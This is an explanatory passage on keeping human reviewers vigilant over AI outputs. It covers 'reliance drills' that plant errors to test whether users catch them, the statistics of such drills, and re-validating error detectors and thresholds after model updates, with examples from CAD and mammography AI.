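An audit can take months to collect enough errors, especially if the model makes few. Planting errors is faster. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI's output and see whether its users reject them. The paper compares this with the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

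In Hunter and colleagues' procedure, the investigators first choose a mistake that is serious but not obvious. They then assess the risk and decide whether to run the drill during normal work or in a separate test. Normal work gives a more realistic result, but the investigators must be able to stop the mistake before it does harm. Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill in live nuclear command and control, for example. Afterwards, the investigators repair any damage, explain the drill to the users and give more training to those who accepted the mistake.

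Only some of the planted errors should be flagged, so that the unflagged ones can measure whether reviewers still check when they have no warning. The planted errors should add little to the normal error rate. One per 100 cases would raise a 6% rate to about 7%, which reviewers would be unlikely to notice.

Hunter and colleagues suggest that a user should pass a drill only by reporting every mistake, which is too strict for difficult work. Someone who catches 90% of errors would pass a drill with ten mistakes only about 35% of the time. A reviewer who catches 45% of errors will, by chance, catch two or fewer out of ten about 10% of the time. Small drills are therefore better for measuring a whole team than for judging one person.

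Hunter and colleagues propose these drills but do not test whether the drills improve decisions. They warn that users may overreact and start to reject good advice, or feel anxious because someone might be trying to trick them. The organisation should therefore track how many correct answers people overturn after a drill, as well as how many errors they catch.

### Checks after an update

Software can change faster than trials can test it. The maker of the CAD software that Alberdi and colleagues studied released at least two new versions of its algorithms after the original trial began. The researchers kept using the old version so that their results would be comparable. Povyakalo and colleagues warn that even a new release of the same tool might affect readers differently.

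The inputs can also change after the threshold is set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms, followed by a trial run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in which the AI did not affect care. The trial run revealed a shift in the data, and the threshold from the past mammograms needed recalibration.

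After each update, engineers can run the new model and detector on a fixed set of familiar cases. If the old version flagged 50 of 1,000 and the new one flags 90, they have to reset the threshold or find more reviewers. They also need recent cases from the live system, because a fixed set doesn't reflect changes in a hospital's scanners or patients.

The number of flags can stay the same while the detector gets worse at finding errors, so engineers should also repeat the test on cases with known answers. A better model often fixes the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose an update cuts the model's errors from 600 to 400, but the detector flags only 180 of the remaining 400, or 45%. If people still correct 70% of flagged errors and 20% of the rest, the catch rate falls from 50% to 42.5%. But the number of uncaught errors also falls, from 300 to 230, so the update is an improvement.

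The improvement is smaller if people trust the new model more. If they now corrected only 5% of the unflagged errors, 263 errors would get through, and nearly half of the improvement would be lost. Engineers cannot find out how many unflagged errors people will correct by running the software on stored cases, so after a major update the organisation needs a new drill or a small trial with the people who use the alarm.
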